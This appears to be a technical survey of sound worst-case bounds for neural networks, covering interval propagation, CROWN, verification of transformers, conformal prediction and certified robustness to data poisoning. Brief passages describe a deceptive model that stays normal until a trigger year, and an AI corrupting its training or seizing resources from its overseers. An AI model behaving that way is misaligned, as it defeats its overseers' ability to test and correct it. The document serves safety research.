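# Sound worst-case bounds in AI safety: methods, scale, costs and effects on capability

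## Average error, worst-case error and one-sided bounds

In machine learning, a worst-case bound is a limit that a system's error cannot exceed in any case within a stated range. Developers more often judge a model by its average error, which they measure by running it on many examples, scoring each answer and taking the mean. The mean describes typical cases well but gives little information about rare ones. Where one failure could do great harm, researchers have therefore looked for ways to prove a limit that covers every case, including untested ones.

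Several families of methods do some version of this for learned systems. *Interval bound propagation* computes lower and upper limits on the value of each neuron in a neural network, layer by layer. *Certified robustness* is a proof that no small change to an input will change a classifier's answer. *Conformal prediction* replaces a single guess with a set of candidate answers that contains the correct one with a chosen frequency. *Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning* learns from a fixed record of past decisions and ranks each possible action by a cautiously low estimate of its value. The literatures on these methods developed mostly separately, but the methods look like variations on one idea, though the resemblance is closer for some than for others.

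### How a low average hides a disaster

Suppose automatic controller A makes a $1 mistake in 2% of its decisions, so its average cost is 2 cents per decision. Controller B makes the $1 mistake in only 1% of its decisions, but once in a million decisions it fails in a way that costs $5,000. B's average cost is lower, at 1.5 cents per decision (1 cent from the small mistakes and half a cent from the large one), but its worst case costs 5,000 times as much as A's.

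The averages in this example are exact, but in practice they are estimated from tests, which can miss rare failures. If B's rare failure cost $1 million instead, B's true average would be $1.01, about fifty times A's. A test on 10,000 random cases would have about a 1% chance of including the failure. The other 99% of the time, B's measured average would be around 1 cent, and B would still look like the better controller. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, a tester would need about three million cases.

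Language models show the same pattern. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models whose developers had trained them to refuse. When the models gave one answer per request, choosing the most likely word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to every request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of requests and Qwen to 64%, although their single answers had been harmful equally often. The researchers also calculate that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produce one harmful output a day on average. (The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%; their footnote conflates the two figures.) According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails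 in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), even OpenAI's simulation of realistic deployment conditions loses resolution once events become rare enough.

An average error also depends on the mix of cases measured, and that mix can change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Any ordinary test before then would find a failure rate near zero. Skill at a task also does not guarantee safety against inputs chosen by an attacker. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) pointed to superhuman game-playing systems that remained highly vulnerable to attack.

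### Christiano's case for worst-case guarantees

Paul Christiano, who directs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that studies how to keep AI systems in line with human intent, has argued since 2018 that alignment requires good behavior in the worst case. His *Low stakes alignment* describes exceptions, where good average behavior is enough because any small set of decisions matters little and developers can retrain the system on its recent mistakes before the damage adds up.

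Christiano aims to lose no more than about ρk√T in total compared with an aligned system, where ρ is the most that a single decision can change the total value, k is the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the loss per decision shrinks toward zero as T increases. The standard proof covers only convex (bowl-shaped) training problems, but Christiano argues informally that neural networks should behave similarly.

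With a million decisions worth at most one unit each and a delay of ten decisions, ρk√T is 1 × 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 units, ignoring the constant, or 1% of what is at stake. If a single decision could destroy the whole million units, the same formula gives ten billion, which is more than there is to lose, so the bound no longer limits losses. Christiano worries about decisions of this kind, such as a system corrupting its own training process or seizing resources from the people overseeing it. The argument from averages depends on correcting the system, which may be impossible after such a decision.

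Christiano's proposal, which *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts, is that the model must behave acceptably on every input and should earn a high reward on average. Only acceptability needs a worst-case guarantee, and it is a much lower standard than good performance. He lowers it further by setting aside plain incompetence, where a system performs badly in unfamiliar situations. He wants to rule out failures in which the system competently pursues a goal nobody intended.

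Even this weaker requirement is hard to meet. An adversary can search for bad inputs during training, but the world is more complicated than any training process, so the system will still fail on inputs the adversary missed. A proof would cover those inputs too, if someone could state precisely what counts as acceptable. Christiano considered the difficulty of worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built by machine learning might be impossible.

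### What a one-sided bound proves

Let S be the set of outcomes that can occur, G the set of safe outcomes, and B a set that some method computes. B is a *sound over-approximation* of S if S ⊆ B, meaning that B contains every possible outcome and perhaps some impossible ones. If B ⊆ G, then S ⊆ B ⊆ G, and the system is safe. If B contains outcomes outside G, we can't tell from B whether the system is safe, because those outcomes may or may not be possible. Similarly, an upper bound of 7 on a loss proves that the loss never reaches 10, but doesn't show whether it ever reaches 6.

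Testing errs in the opposite direction because the outcomes a tester observes are a subset of S. One bad outcome is enough to prove the system unsafe, but the unobserved outcomes could still be bad no matter how many good ones the tester sees.

Statistical estimates can be too high or too low. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations so that it produces harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The estimates are correct on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate may fall below the true risk and make a developer who relies on it too confident.

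The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now pursues estimates because, as its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains, developers need to know how frequent catastrophic inputs are even when testers cannot find one. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to build an estimator that holds up under attack and train the model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

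A method has *soundness* if whatever it certifies as safe is safe under its stated assumptions. A method that never certifies anything is therefore sound. *Completeness* means that a method can establish every true claim of the kind it checks, so a method that certified everything would be complete but worthless. *Tightness* is how close a bound lies to the true worst case. A sound method's guarantee may not hold in practice if its assumptions are false. Albarghouthi (2021) warns in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that many proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, whereas computers round them, so a network that passes such a proof may still fail on an actual machine.

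### Abstract interpretation

The general theory of sound over-approximation comes from the study of ordinary software. Patrick and Radhia Cousot set it out in a 1977 paper as *abstract interpretation*, a way to prove facts about every possible run of a program without running it. *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2024) traces the work to a 1973 summer school, where the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra proved programs correct by inventing invariants, statements that hold every time a program passes a given point. Radhia Cousot wanted to calculate the invariants instead, and started with intervals, which she knew from numerical analysis.

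Loops were the obstacle, because an interval analysis could need a separate pass for each iteration. For a program that sets i to 1 and keeps adding 1 while i is less than some large number m, the analysis produces [1, 1], then [1, 2], then [1, 3], and so on up to m. The Cousots solved this with *widening*, which replaces an upper limit that keeps growing with the largest integer the machine can hold. The analysis then stops and concludes that i ends up between m and that largest integer. This is correct but almost useless, since i ends up equal to m. Further passes that take account of the loop condition, i < m, lower the limit and recover the exact answer.

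By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can answer a nontrivial question about what programs compute correctly for every program, so an analysis that always stops and is always sound must sometimes be imprecise. The Cousots accepted this imprecision but insisted on proving soundness against a formal definition of program execution. Cousot recalls that they found errors in earlier published analyses, including a wrong rule for tracking the signs of numbers.

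### Why bounds come out loose

Ordinary neural networks have no open-ended loops, but bounds on their outputs can still be imprecise. Albarghouthi gives the example of a tiny network in which one neuron computes −x and the next adds the result to x, so the output is always 0. Interval arithmetic, however, treats the two terms of the sum as unrelated. For x in [0, 1], −x lies in [−1, 0], and adding the lower limits and then the upper limits gives [0 − 1, 1 + 0] = [−1, 1]. An output of −1 would require x to be 0 in one term and 1 in the other.

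The interval is sound because it contains 0. It proves that the output never exceeds 2, but not that it never exceeds 0.5, which is also true. More computation can tighten the interval. If the input range is cut in half, the same arithmetic gives [−0.5, 0.5] on each half, and with n equal pieces the limits shrink to ±1/n. But the number of boxes to check grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so ten pieces for each of 100 inputs make 10¹⁰⁰ boxes. Another remedy is to track how quantities depend on each other. If x is written as 0.5 + 0.5e, where e can be anything from −1 to 1 and is kept as a symbol throughout the calculation, then x − x cancels to exactly 0, though this requires more bookkeeping.

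### A common template

A method of this kind has four parts. The *uncertainty set* contains the inputs, models or reward functions that the worst case ranges over. The *bound* limits how bad the outcome can be for any member of that set. The *decision rule* uses the bound in place of the unknown true value, and the *slack* is the difference between the bound and the true value.

Let v(a, u) be the value of action a when the unknown quantity is u. The true worst case w(a) is the smallest v(a, u) over all u in the uncertainty set. The method computes some L(a) ≤ w(a), the decision rule uses L(a), and the slack is w(a) − L(a). Suppose a company deploys a system only if L is at least 0. If a good system has w = 0.3 and L = −0.2, the company rejects it although it is safe, because the slack is 0.5. The company never deploys a system whose w is below 0, however loose the bound, because L is then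 also below 0.

The methods differ in what u represents and in how strongly they guarantee that L ≤ w. Certified robustness has two rows below because researchers establish it in two ways. One is to pass bounds through a network. The other is *randomized smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a safe radius from the vote.

| Method | What the worst case ranges over | Guarantee | Decision rule |
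|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | Inputs: every change up to a set size | Certain | Certify the answer or leave it unproved |
| Randomized smoothing | Inputs: every change up to a set size | Probable | Certify a radius or abstain |
| Conformal prediction | No fixed set; chance covers the draw of calibration and test samples | On average over cases | Output a set of answers |
| Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning | Models or reward functions that fit the data | Probable | Choose the action with the highest lower bound |

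A probable guarantee fails in at most a chosen share of runs. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* gets such a guarantee from random samples and a tool that checks robustness around one point at a time. The number of samples it needs does not grow with the size of the input or the number of classes, but the samples must be independent draws from the data distribution, an assumption that interval bounds do not need.

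Conformal prediction fits the template worst because it controls how often errors occur. For example, a diagnostic system that produces sets of possible illnesses could always include the true illness for the 90% of patients who are easy to diagnose and never include it for the other 10%. The system would have exactly 90% coverage, but the patients it fails may be the ones for whom an error is most dangerous. Researchers can add a worst-case guarantee that coverage holds even if an attacker alters the inputs. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) does this by combining conformal sets with neural network verification, and *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) uses randomized smoothing. Coverage is still an average across patients, because the worst case is taken only over the attacker's changes.

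Theorems about pessimism assume a lower bound that holds with high probability, but many working algorithms use a substitute that is easier to compute, such as the lowest of several networks' estimates or an estimate minus a hand-tuned penalty. Suppose five networks learn from the same data and value an untried action at between 8 and 10, when its true value is 3. The lowest estimate, 8, is more cautious than the mean but still far too high, so L ≤ w fails and the theorems don't apply. The algorithm may still perform well, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

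## How interval and linear bounds are computed through a neural network

Methods that pass bounds through a network avoid this gap between theorem and algorithm. In exact arithmetic, the lower bound they compute never exceeds the true worst case, and the proof takes only a few lines. Researchers mostly use them to certify robustness, which Albarghouthi says is popular because it is general. Robustness requires only that a tiny change to a picture not change the network's answer, so it can be stated mathematically even though nobody can define mathematically what counts as a picture of a cat.

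### The robustness problem

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class, and the classifier's output is the class with the highest score.

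A classifier is robust at an input x₀ with correct class y if y keeps the highest score for every x whose coordinates all lie within a perturbation radius ε of those of x₀. Let f(x) be the score of y minus the score of another class. For each other class, a verifier has to show that the minimum of f over this box of inputs is above 0.

Failing to find a bad input does not prove that none exists. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked an image of a handwritten eight with 200 steps of gradient search from each of ten random starting points. The network still classified the worst image they found as an eight, but an exhaustive search then found a change within the same radius that made the network classify the image as a two.

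An exact method can treat each ReLU as either active, passing its input through, or inactive, outputting 0. Once we fix the state of every ReLU, the network is a linear function, and linear programming finds its minimum efficiently. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system with 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Its algorithm considers a ReLU's two states separately only when it has to. For example, it proved that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

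Katz and colleagues also argued that deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a forbidden output is *NP-complete*. This means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so no algorithm can decide it quickly for every network unless all such problems can be solved quickly. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*.

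The proof builds a network that encodes 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". True becomes 1, false becomes 0, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. A clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one of its terms is 1 and 0 if all of them are 0. With m clauses, the sum of the clause values is m exactly when the truth values satisfy every clause. Because a network accepts any real number as input, the construction must also rule out values like 0.4. The component that Katz and colleagues designed for this accepted every number between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. A method that could always decide quickly whether such a network can output m, with all these components at 0, could also solve 3SAT quickly.

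The problem stays hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. These results apply to the worst network of a given size, and the problem may be much easier for a trained network. In the collision-avoidance tests, for example, the search could ignore many of the ReLUs.

### Interval bound propagation

IBP gives up exactness and keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. For the step Wx + b it is convenient to describe the box of possible inputs by its centre μ and its radius r, both vectors. Any point in the box is μ + d, where no entry d_j is larger in size than r_j, so the layer computes

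W(μ + d) + b = (Wμ + b) + Wd.

The i-th entry of Wd is the sum of W_ij d_j over all j. It is largest when every d_j has size r_j and the same sign as W_ij, which gives the sum of |W_ij| r_j. Reversing all the signs gives the smallest value. The new box therefore has centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r, where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. For example, suppose a neuron with weights 2 and −3 and constant 1 receives inputs of 1 and 0, each uncertain by ±0.1. The centre is 2·1 − 3·0 + 1 = 3 and the radius is 2·0.1 + 3·0.1 = 0.5, so the value lies in [2.5, 3.5].

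ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so an input in [l, u] gives an output in [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Applying the function to both endpoints also gives the bounds for any other increasing function.

Soundness follows by induction over the layers. The starting box contains every allowed input by definition. If the box for layer k − 1 contains every value that layer can take, then the box for layer k contains every value layer k can take, because the rules above produce a box that contains the image of everything in the previous one. Repeating this step extends the guarantee to the output. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) implements IBP in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Its argument runs over the nodes of the network's computation graph in the order the network evaluates them.

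The simplest certificate compares the intervals of the final scores. If the lower limit for the correct class is above the upper limit for every other class, the answer cannot change. Gowal and colleagues tighten this by merging the subtraction of scores into the last layer. Suppose the correct class has score 3h and another class has score 2h, for a neuron h in [1, 2]. Computed separately, the intervals are [3, 6] and [2, 4], so the lower bound on the difference is 3 − 4 = −1, which is too low to certify the answer. If we subtract first, the difference is h, which is at least 1.

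### How looseness arises and grows

The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, so its true range for x in [−1, 1] is [0, 1]. IBP bounds both x and −x by [−1, 1], each ReLU by [0, 1], and the sum by [0, 2]. This is too wide for the same reason as in the earlier example of −x + x.

Splitting the input range at zero fixes this. For x in [−1, 0], the first ReLU gives exactly 0 and the second gives [0, 1], so the sum is in [0, 1]. For x in [0, 1], the two ReLUs swap ranges and the sum is again in [0, 1], so the bound over the whole input range is [0, 1], which is exact. Two pieces are enough here because both ReLUs are linear on either side of zero.

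Depth makes matters worse, even without any ReLUs. Let every layer multiply a pair of numbers by

W = [[1, 1], [1, −1]],

so that (a, b) becomes (a + b, a − b). If a and b each range over [−r, r], both outputs range over [−2r, 2r], and IBP gets these limits exactly right. But the outputs cannot both be 2r, because that would require a = 2r. The true set is a diamond and the box around it has twice the area. The next layer starts from the whole box, including corners that no input reaches, and IBP doubles the radius again.

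The exact effect of two layers, however, is only to double the pair, since (a + b) + (a − b) = 2a and (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b. After 2k layers the true radius is 2ᵏr, but IBP doubles the radius at every layer and gives 4ᵏr. The computed width is therefore 2ᵏ times the true one, or 1,024 times after 20 layers. Each IBP step gives the tightest possible intervals for its input intervals, so the whole error comes from discarding the relation between the two numbers.

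### CROWN's backward pass

*Linear relaxation* keeps some of these relations. Instead of a pair of constants for each neuron, it uses a pair of straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU lies in [l, u] with l below 0 and u above it, the ReLU is *unstable*, meaning that it can be in either state. The line from (l, 0) to (u, u) then lies above the ReLU's graph, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below it:

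αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

A stable ReLU needs no approximation, since it equals either z or 0 throughout the range.

In the absolute-value example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both ReLUs. The upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2, which add up to 1. With α = 1, the lower lines are x and −x, which add up to 0. The relaxation therefore bounds the output to [0, 1] without any splitting.

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, extends the calculation to deep networks by working backward from the output. To find a lower bound, it starts with the output written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLUs. A ReLU with a positive weight gets its lower line, and a ReLU with a negative weight gets its upper line, because a larger value there makes the output smaller. The result is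 a linear function of that layer's inputs. Those inputs are in turn weighted sums of the previous layer's ReLUs, so we can substitute and repeat until only the network's own input x remains. That leaves f(x) ≥ a·x + c for some vector a and constant c. On the box around x₀, the minimum of the right-hand side is

a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …),

which takes one line of code. In the linear network with the matrix W, the backward pass multiplies the matrices together before it looks at the input box, so the cancellations happen and the bound is exact.

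Computing the lines requires limits l and u for every hidden neuron. CROWN computes these limits by treating each neuron as the output and running a backward pass from it, one layer after another.

### Adjusting the slopes

Any α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, but α affects how tight the bound is. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. In their tests on networks of four to seven layers, this rule raised the largest radius they could certify by 19% to 26% compared with an earlier method that gave both lines the same slope.

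The rule considers each neuron alone, and that can backfire. Shrink the input range in the absolute-value example from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0.9]. The first ReLU now has u = 0.9 and l = −1, so its slope is 0. The second has u = 1 and l = −0.9, so its slope is 1. The lower bound becomes 0 − x, which falls to −0.9 at x = 0.9, although the true minimum is still 0. Even plain IBP gets 0 here, so linear relaxation isn't always the tighter method. (Both bounds are sound, so a verifier that computes both can keep the better one.)

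In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) choose the slopes by gradient ascent on the final bound, a method now known as α-CROWN. With slopes α₁ and α₂, the lower bound in the example is the minimum of (α₁ − α₂)x. Moving the slopes from (0, 1) to (0.25, 0.75) raises the bound from −0.9 to −0.45, and equal slopes raise it to 0. Every setting of the slopes gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time.

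Linear programming would find the best slopes for fixed limits l and u. α-CROWN can give tighter bounds because it also adjusts the slopes used to compute l and u, and tighter limits bring the lines closer to the ReLU at every later step.

### Branch and bound

Verifiers use *branch and bound* to get from a sound bound to a definite answer. If the lower bound on f is not above 0, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU's input z is at least 0 and one where z is negative. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the bound usually improves. A case is proved once its lower bound is positive, and the verifier keeps splitting the others until it has proved them all or found an actual bad input. If it stops early, the lowest bound among the cases is still a sound bound for the whole problem.

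In the absolute-value network, splitting on the first ReLU also splits the input range at zero. Deeper in a network, a condition like z ≥ 0 cuts the input box at an angle, and ordinary bound propagation cannot use it. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds the condition to the backward pass with a multiplier β ≥ 0.

Suppose the backward pass has arrived at 2x − y, with x and y in [−1, 1], in a case where a split has imposed x − y ≥ 0. Ignoring the condition gives a minimum of −3, at x = −1 and y = 1, a point that violates it. Wherever the condition holds, subtracting β(x − y) can only lower the expression, so

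2x − y ≥ 2x − y − β(x − y).

With β = 1, the right-hand side is just x, and its minimum of −1 is the true answer. With β = 3, it is −x + 2y, whose minimum is −3 again, so the bound is still correct but no tighter. As with the slopes, gradient ascent can search for a good β without making the bound unsound.

Xu and colleagues had noticed that splitting alone does not make bound propagation complete, because some cases contain no inputs. For example, suppose we want to prove that ReLU(x + 0.1) + ReLU(0.1 − x), which is never below 0.2, stays above 0.1. The case where both ReLUs are inactive is empty, because x cannot be both below −0.1 and above 0.1. A method that ignores these conditions computes an output of 0 for this case and fails to prove the claim, with no ReLUs left to split. Xu and colleagues therefore use a linear program to check whether such a case is empty. β-CROWN can often detect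 this directly. In this example, adding β times each ReLU's input gives a lower bound of β(x + 0.1) + β(0.1 − x) = 0.2β, which grows without limit as β increases. This can happen only if the case is empty.

### What the bounds cost to compute

In a network with m layers of n neurons, a forward pass takes about mn² multiplications, and IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes. CROWN's computation grows as m²n³, mainly because it runs a backward pass for every neuron. With ten layers of 1,000 neurons, CROWN takes roughly 5,000 times as much computation as IBP, ignoring constant factors. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues needed about 50 seconds per image on one processor core for a network with six layers of 2,048 neurons. Reluplex could take several hours to find the exact radius for one input to a network of 300 neurons.

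Branch and bound can still take exponential time, but bounds that are quick to compute let it check many more cases. Linear programs are hard to run in parallel on graphics processors, whereas bound propagation consists of matrix operations, which those processors are designed to do. Xu and colleagues report a speedup of about 30 times over a basic search that used linear programs, and Wang and colleagues report up to three orders of magnitude. The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, won the 2021 verification competition.

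Extra computation can produce more proofs. George and colleagues tried several methods on 30 problems about handwritten-digit classifiers. Their implementation of IBP proved none in 6 seconds, and their implementation of CROWN proved 6 in 23 seconds. An outside implementation of α-CROWN reported 13 proofs in about 8 seconds, though Lean had not checked them. The times depend on the quality of the programs as well as the methods. IBP remains useful largely because developers can train networks to suit it. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that training for IBP works better than training with tighter linear bounds.

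Guaranteeing soundness on a real machine takes still more computation, because the proofs have to cover rounding. George and colleagues built a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic in Lean. One stage of designing a neural controller took 0.015 seconds in ordinary software and about 20 minutes in this model. They assume that a graphics processor agrees with the model, which developers can test but have not proved.

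### Bounding attention

Language models are *transformers*, whose attention layers contain operations that the rules above don't cover. For each word, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies queries by keys to score how relevant the words are to one another, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. Both factors in these multiplications depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights. An attention layer is therefore not linear, even before any activation function.

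To bound a product qk, with q in [q₁, q₂] and k in [k₁, k₂], we can start from the fact that (q − q₁)(k − k₁) is never negative. Multiplying out gives

qk ≥ k₁q + q₁k − q₁k₁,

and the right-hand side is linear in q and k, so its graph is a plane. Starting from (q₂ − q)(k₂ − k) ≥ 0 gives a second plane, qk ≥ k₂q + q₂k − q₂k₂. Upper bounds come from the mixed products in the same way. If q and k both lie in [−1, 1], the two lower planes are −q − k − 1 and q + k − 1. At q = k = 1, where the product is 1, the first plane gives −3 and the second gives exactly 1. At q = k = −1 it is the other way round.

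An earlier transformer verifier always used the first plane. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses both. The maximum of two lower planes A and B is a tighter bound than either, but it has a crease where they meet, and the number of planes grows exponentially as creased bounds pass through many layers. The paper therefore rewrites max(A, B) as A + ReLU(B − A), because existing tools can relax a ReLU. Replacing this ReLU with a lower line of adjustable slope α gives A + α(B − A), a blend of the two planes. In the example, α = ½ gives a flat bound of −1, which is never off by more than 2, while each plane alone is off by 4 at its worst corner.

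*Softmax*, the function that turns scores into weights, divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Each weight rises with its own score and falls with the others, so interval limits are easy to find. For two words with scores in [−1, 1], each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. The weights must add up to 1, but the intervals also allow both to be 0.88. A linear verifier can break softmax down into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. The graphs of the exponential and (for positive numbers) the reciprocal both curve upward, so a tangent gives a lower bound and the line joining the two ends of the range gives an upper bound. The product needs planes again, as does the later multiplication by the values, and each approximation adds some slack.

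Liu and colleagues tested their method on ten small transformers, including TinyBERT, a compressed language model. These transformers classify text as positive or negative and do not generate it. The method was more precise than the earlier verifier on most of the 1,400 verification tasks, but somewhat slower.

### Bounds over parameters

Interval arithmetic still works when the weights vary along with the inputs. If a weight lies in [1, 2] and its input in [−1, 3], their product lies between −2 and 6, the smallest and largest of the four products of endpoints. A verifier can therefore bound the outputs of a whole set of networks at once.

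*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) uses this to study attackers who tamper with training data. The uncertainty set contains every dataset the attacker could produce, either by changing examples within fixed limits or by inserting a few arbitrary ones. Training consists of many small updates, each subtracting a multiple of the gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest) from the parameters. The method starts with the known initial parameters. At each update, it bounds the gradient over all parameters in the current box and all allowed changes to the data, then subtracts the same multiple of those bounds to get a new box. The earlier induction over layers becomes an induction over updates, which shows that the final box contains every model the attacker could have caused. If all of these models give the same answer to a question, the attack cannot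 change that answer. The same calculation covers removing one person's data or replacing it with another's, which matters for privacy.

Bounds can loosen over thousands of updates. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and each update moves it a tenth of the way toward the average of ten labels, so θ becomes θ − 0.1(θ − ȳ), where ȳ is the average. An attacker can shift one label by up to 1, which shifts ȳ by up to 0.1. Simple interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of θ as unrelated, so if the interval for θ has radius r, each update increases it to 1.1r + 0.01. Starting from 0, the radius reaches 11.6 after 50 updates. Collecting the terms first gives 0.9θ + 0.1ȳ, and the radius then never exceeds 0.1. Sosnin and colleagues also compute tighter bounds with mixed-integer programming, an exact but slower kind of optimization.

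In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) start instead with a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an existing task, and look for the largest region around the current parameters in which every model meets it. A developer can then update the model with any data and algorithm, and if the new parameters fall outside the region, move them to the nearest point in it. When the region is a box, this means clipping each parameter to its limits. With several earlier tasks, the parameters have to stay in the overlap of the tasks' regions.

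The guarantee covers every permitted update, but the requirement is an average over the old task's data, so the guarantee doesn't extend to individual cases. The researchers estimate that average from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability. It also doesn't ensure that the model learns the new task. A region containing only the current parameters would be safe but would prevent all learning, so the region's size matters. In tests on image recognition, hate-speech detection and adaptation to new languages, the method matched or beat techniques without proven guarantees at preventing a model from forgetting old tasks.

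*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses Abstract Gradient Training to bound the *generalization gap*, the difference between a model's average error on new data and on its training data. By a classical result, the expected gap is at most s if replacing any one training example changes the loss on any case by at most s. For deep networks, mathematicians could usually calculate s only under restrictive assumptions. Abstract Gradient Training can compute a sound value for s directly by treating every possible replacement as a change an attacker could make to the training data.

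That value holds for one training set S, whereas the classical result needs an average over all the training sets that might have been drawn. The two researchers bridge the gap by also bounding what happens when 2, 3 or more examples change. They define B(S) as the largest value of s(S′)e^(−βd) over all datasets S′, where d is the number of examples in which S′ differs from S and β sets how quickly distant datasets stop counting. For n training examples, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

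expected gap ≤ B(S) · exp(β√(n ln(1/δ)/2) + nβ²/8).

If β is 1/√n and δ is 5%, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for any n. The bound is finite only if the computed set of reachable parameters is bounded, which the method checks in each case. The bound limits the gap averaged over possible training sets, so a particular trained model may have a larger gap. In experiments ranging from toy problems to small classifiers trained on top of large language models, the bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than those from other sound methods.

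## Guarantees from sampling: conformal prediction and randomized smoothing

All of these methods trace a network's arithmetic, so they need access to its weights, and their bounds take longer to compute and tend to loosen as the network grows. Sampling methods only require running the model and recording its outputs. Their formulas use the number of runs and don't involve the number of parameters, so the same calculation works for a thousand weights or a trillion. Each run takes more compute on a larger model, but the number of runs required stays the same.

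Sampling methods give up certainty, because an unlucky sample can produce a false guarantee. The sample also has to resemble the cases the guarantee covers, and many guarantees limit only an average over those cases.

### Counting failures

Suppose a tester runs a system on 1,000 independent random cases and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when q is 0.3%. A higher rate would make this result even less likely, so the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. A tester who always uses this method will set the limit too low in at most 5% of tests.

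The *Clopper-Pearson bound* extends the argument to tests with some failures. For k failures in n trials, it is the highest failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have at least a 5% chance. One failure in 1,000 trials gives a bound of 0.47%. The bound is valid for any sample size because it uses exact probabilities.

With no failures in n trials, the 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, which is why the earlier controller example needed about three million cases for a one-in-a-million failure. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer trials than tightening the bound this much, since going from 95% to 99.9% only raises the 3 to 6.9.

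The same bound can determine when a classifier should answer "I don't know". Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, compute an upper limit on the error rate among all predictions above a given confidence cutoff. They start with the highest cutoff and lower it as long as the limit stays below the error rate the user will accept. With high probability, the classifier's error rate on the inputs it still answers then meets that target.

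### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes the model's errors as given and enlarges its answers until they contain the truth often enough. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s. The most widely used version, *split* conformal prediction, sets aside some labeled examples for calibration and has four steps:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when the answer y fits the input x badly. For a classifier, this can be 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to y.
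2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of n calibration examples that the model did not see in training.
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the error rate that the user allows.
4. For a new input, output every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration scores and a 10% error rate, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the method outputs every class that the model gives a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives a picture a 55% probability of showing a fox squirrel, 30% a gray squirrel and 10% a marmot, the method outputs both squirrel classes.

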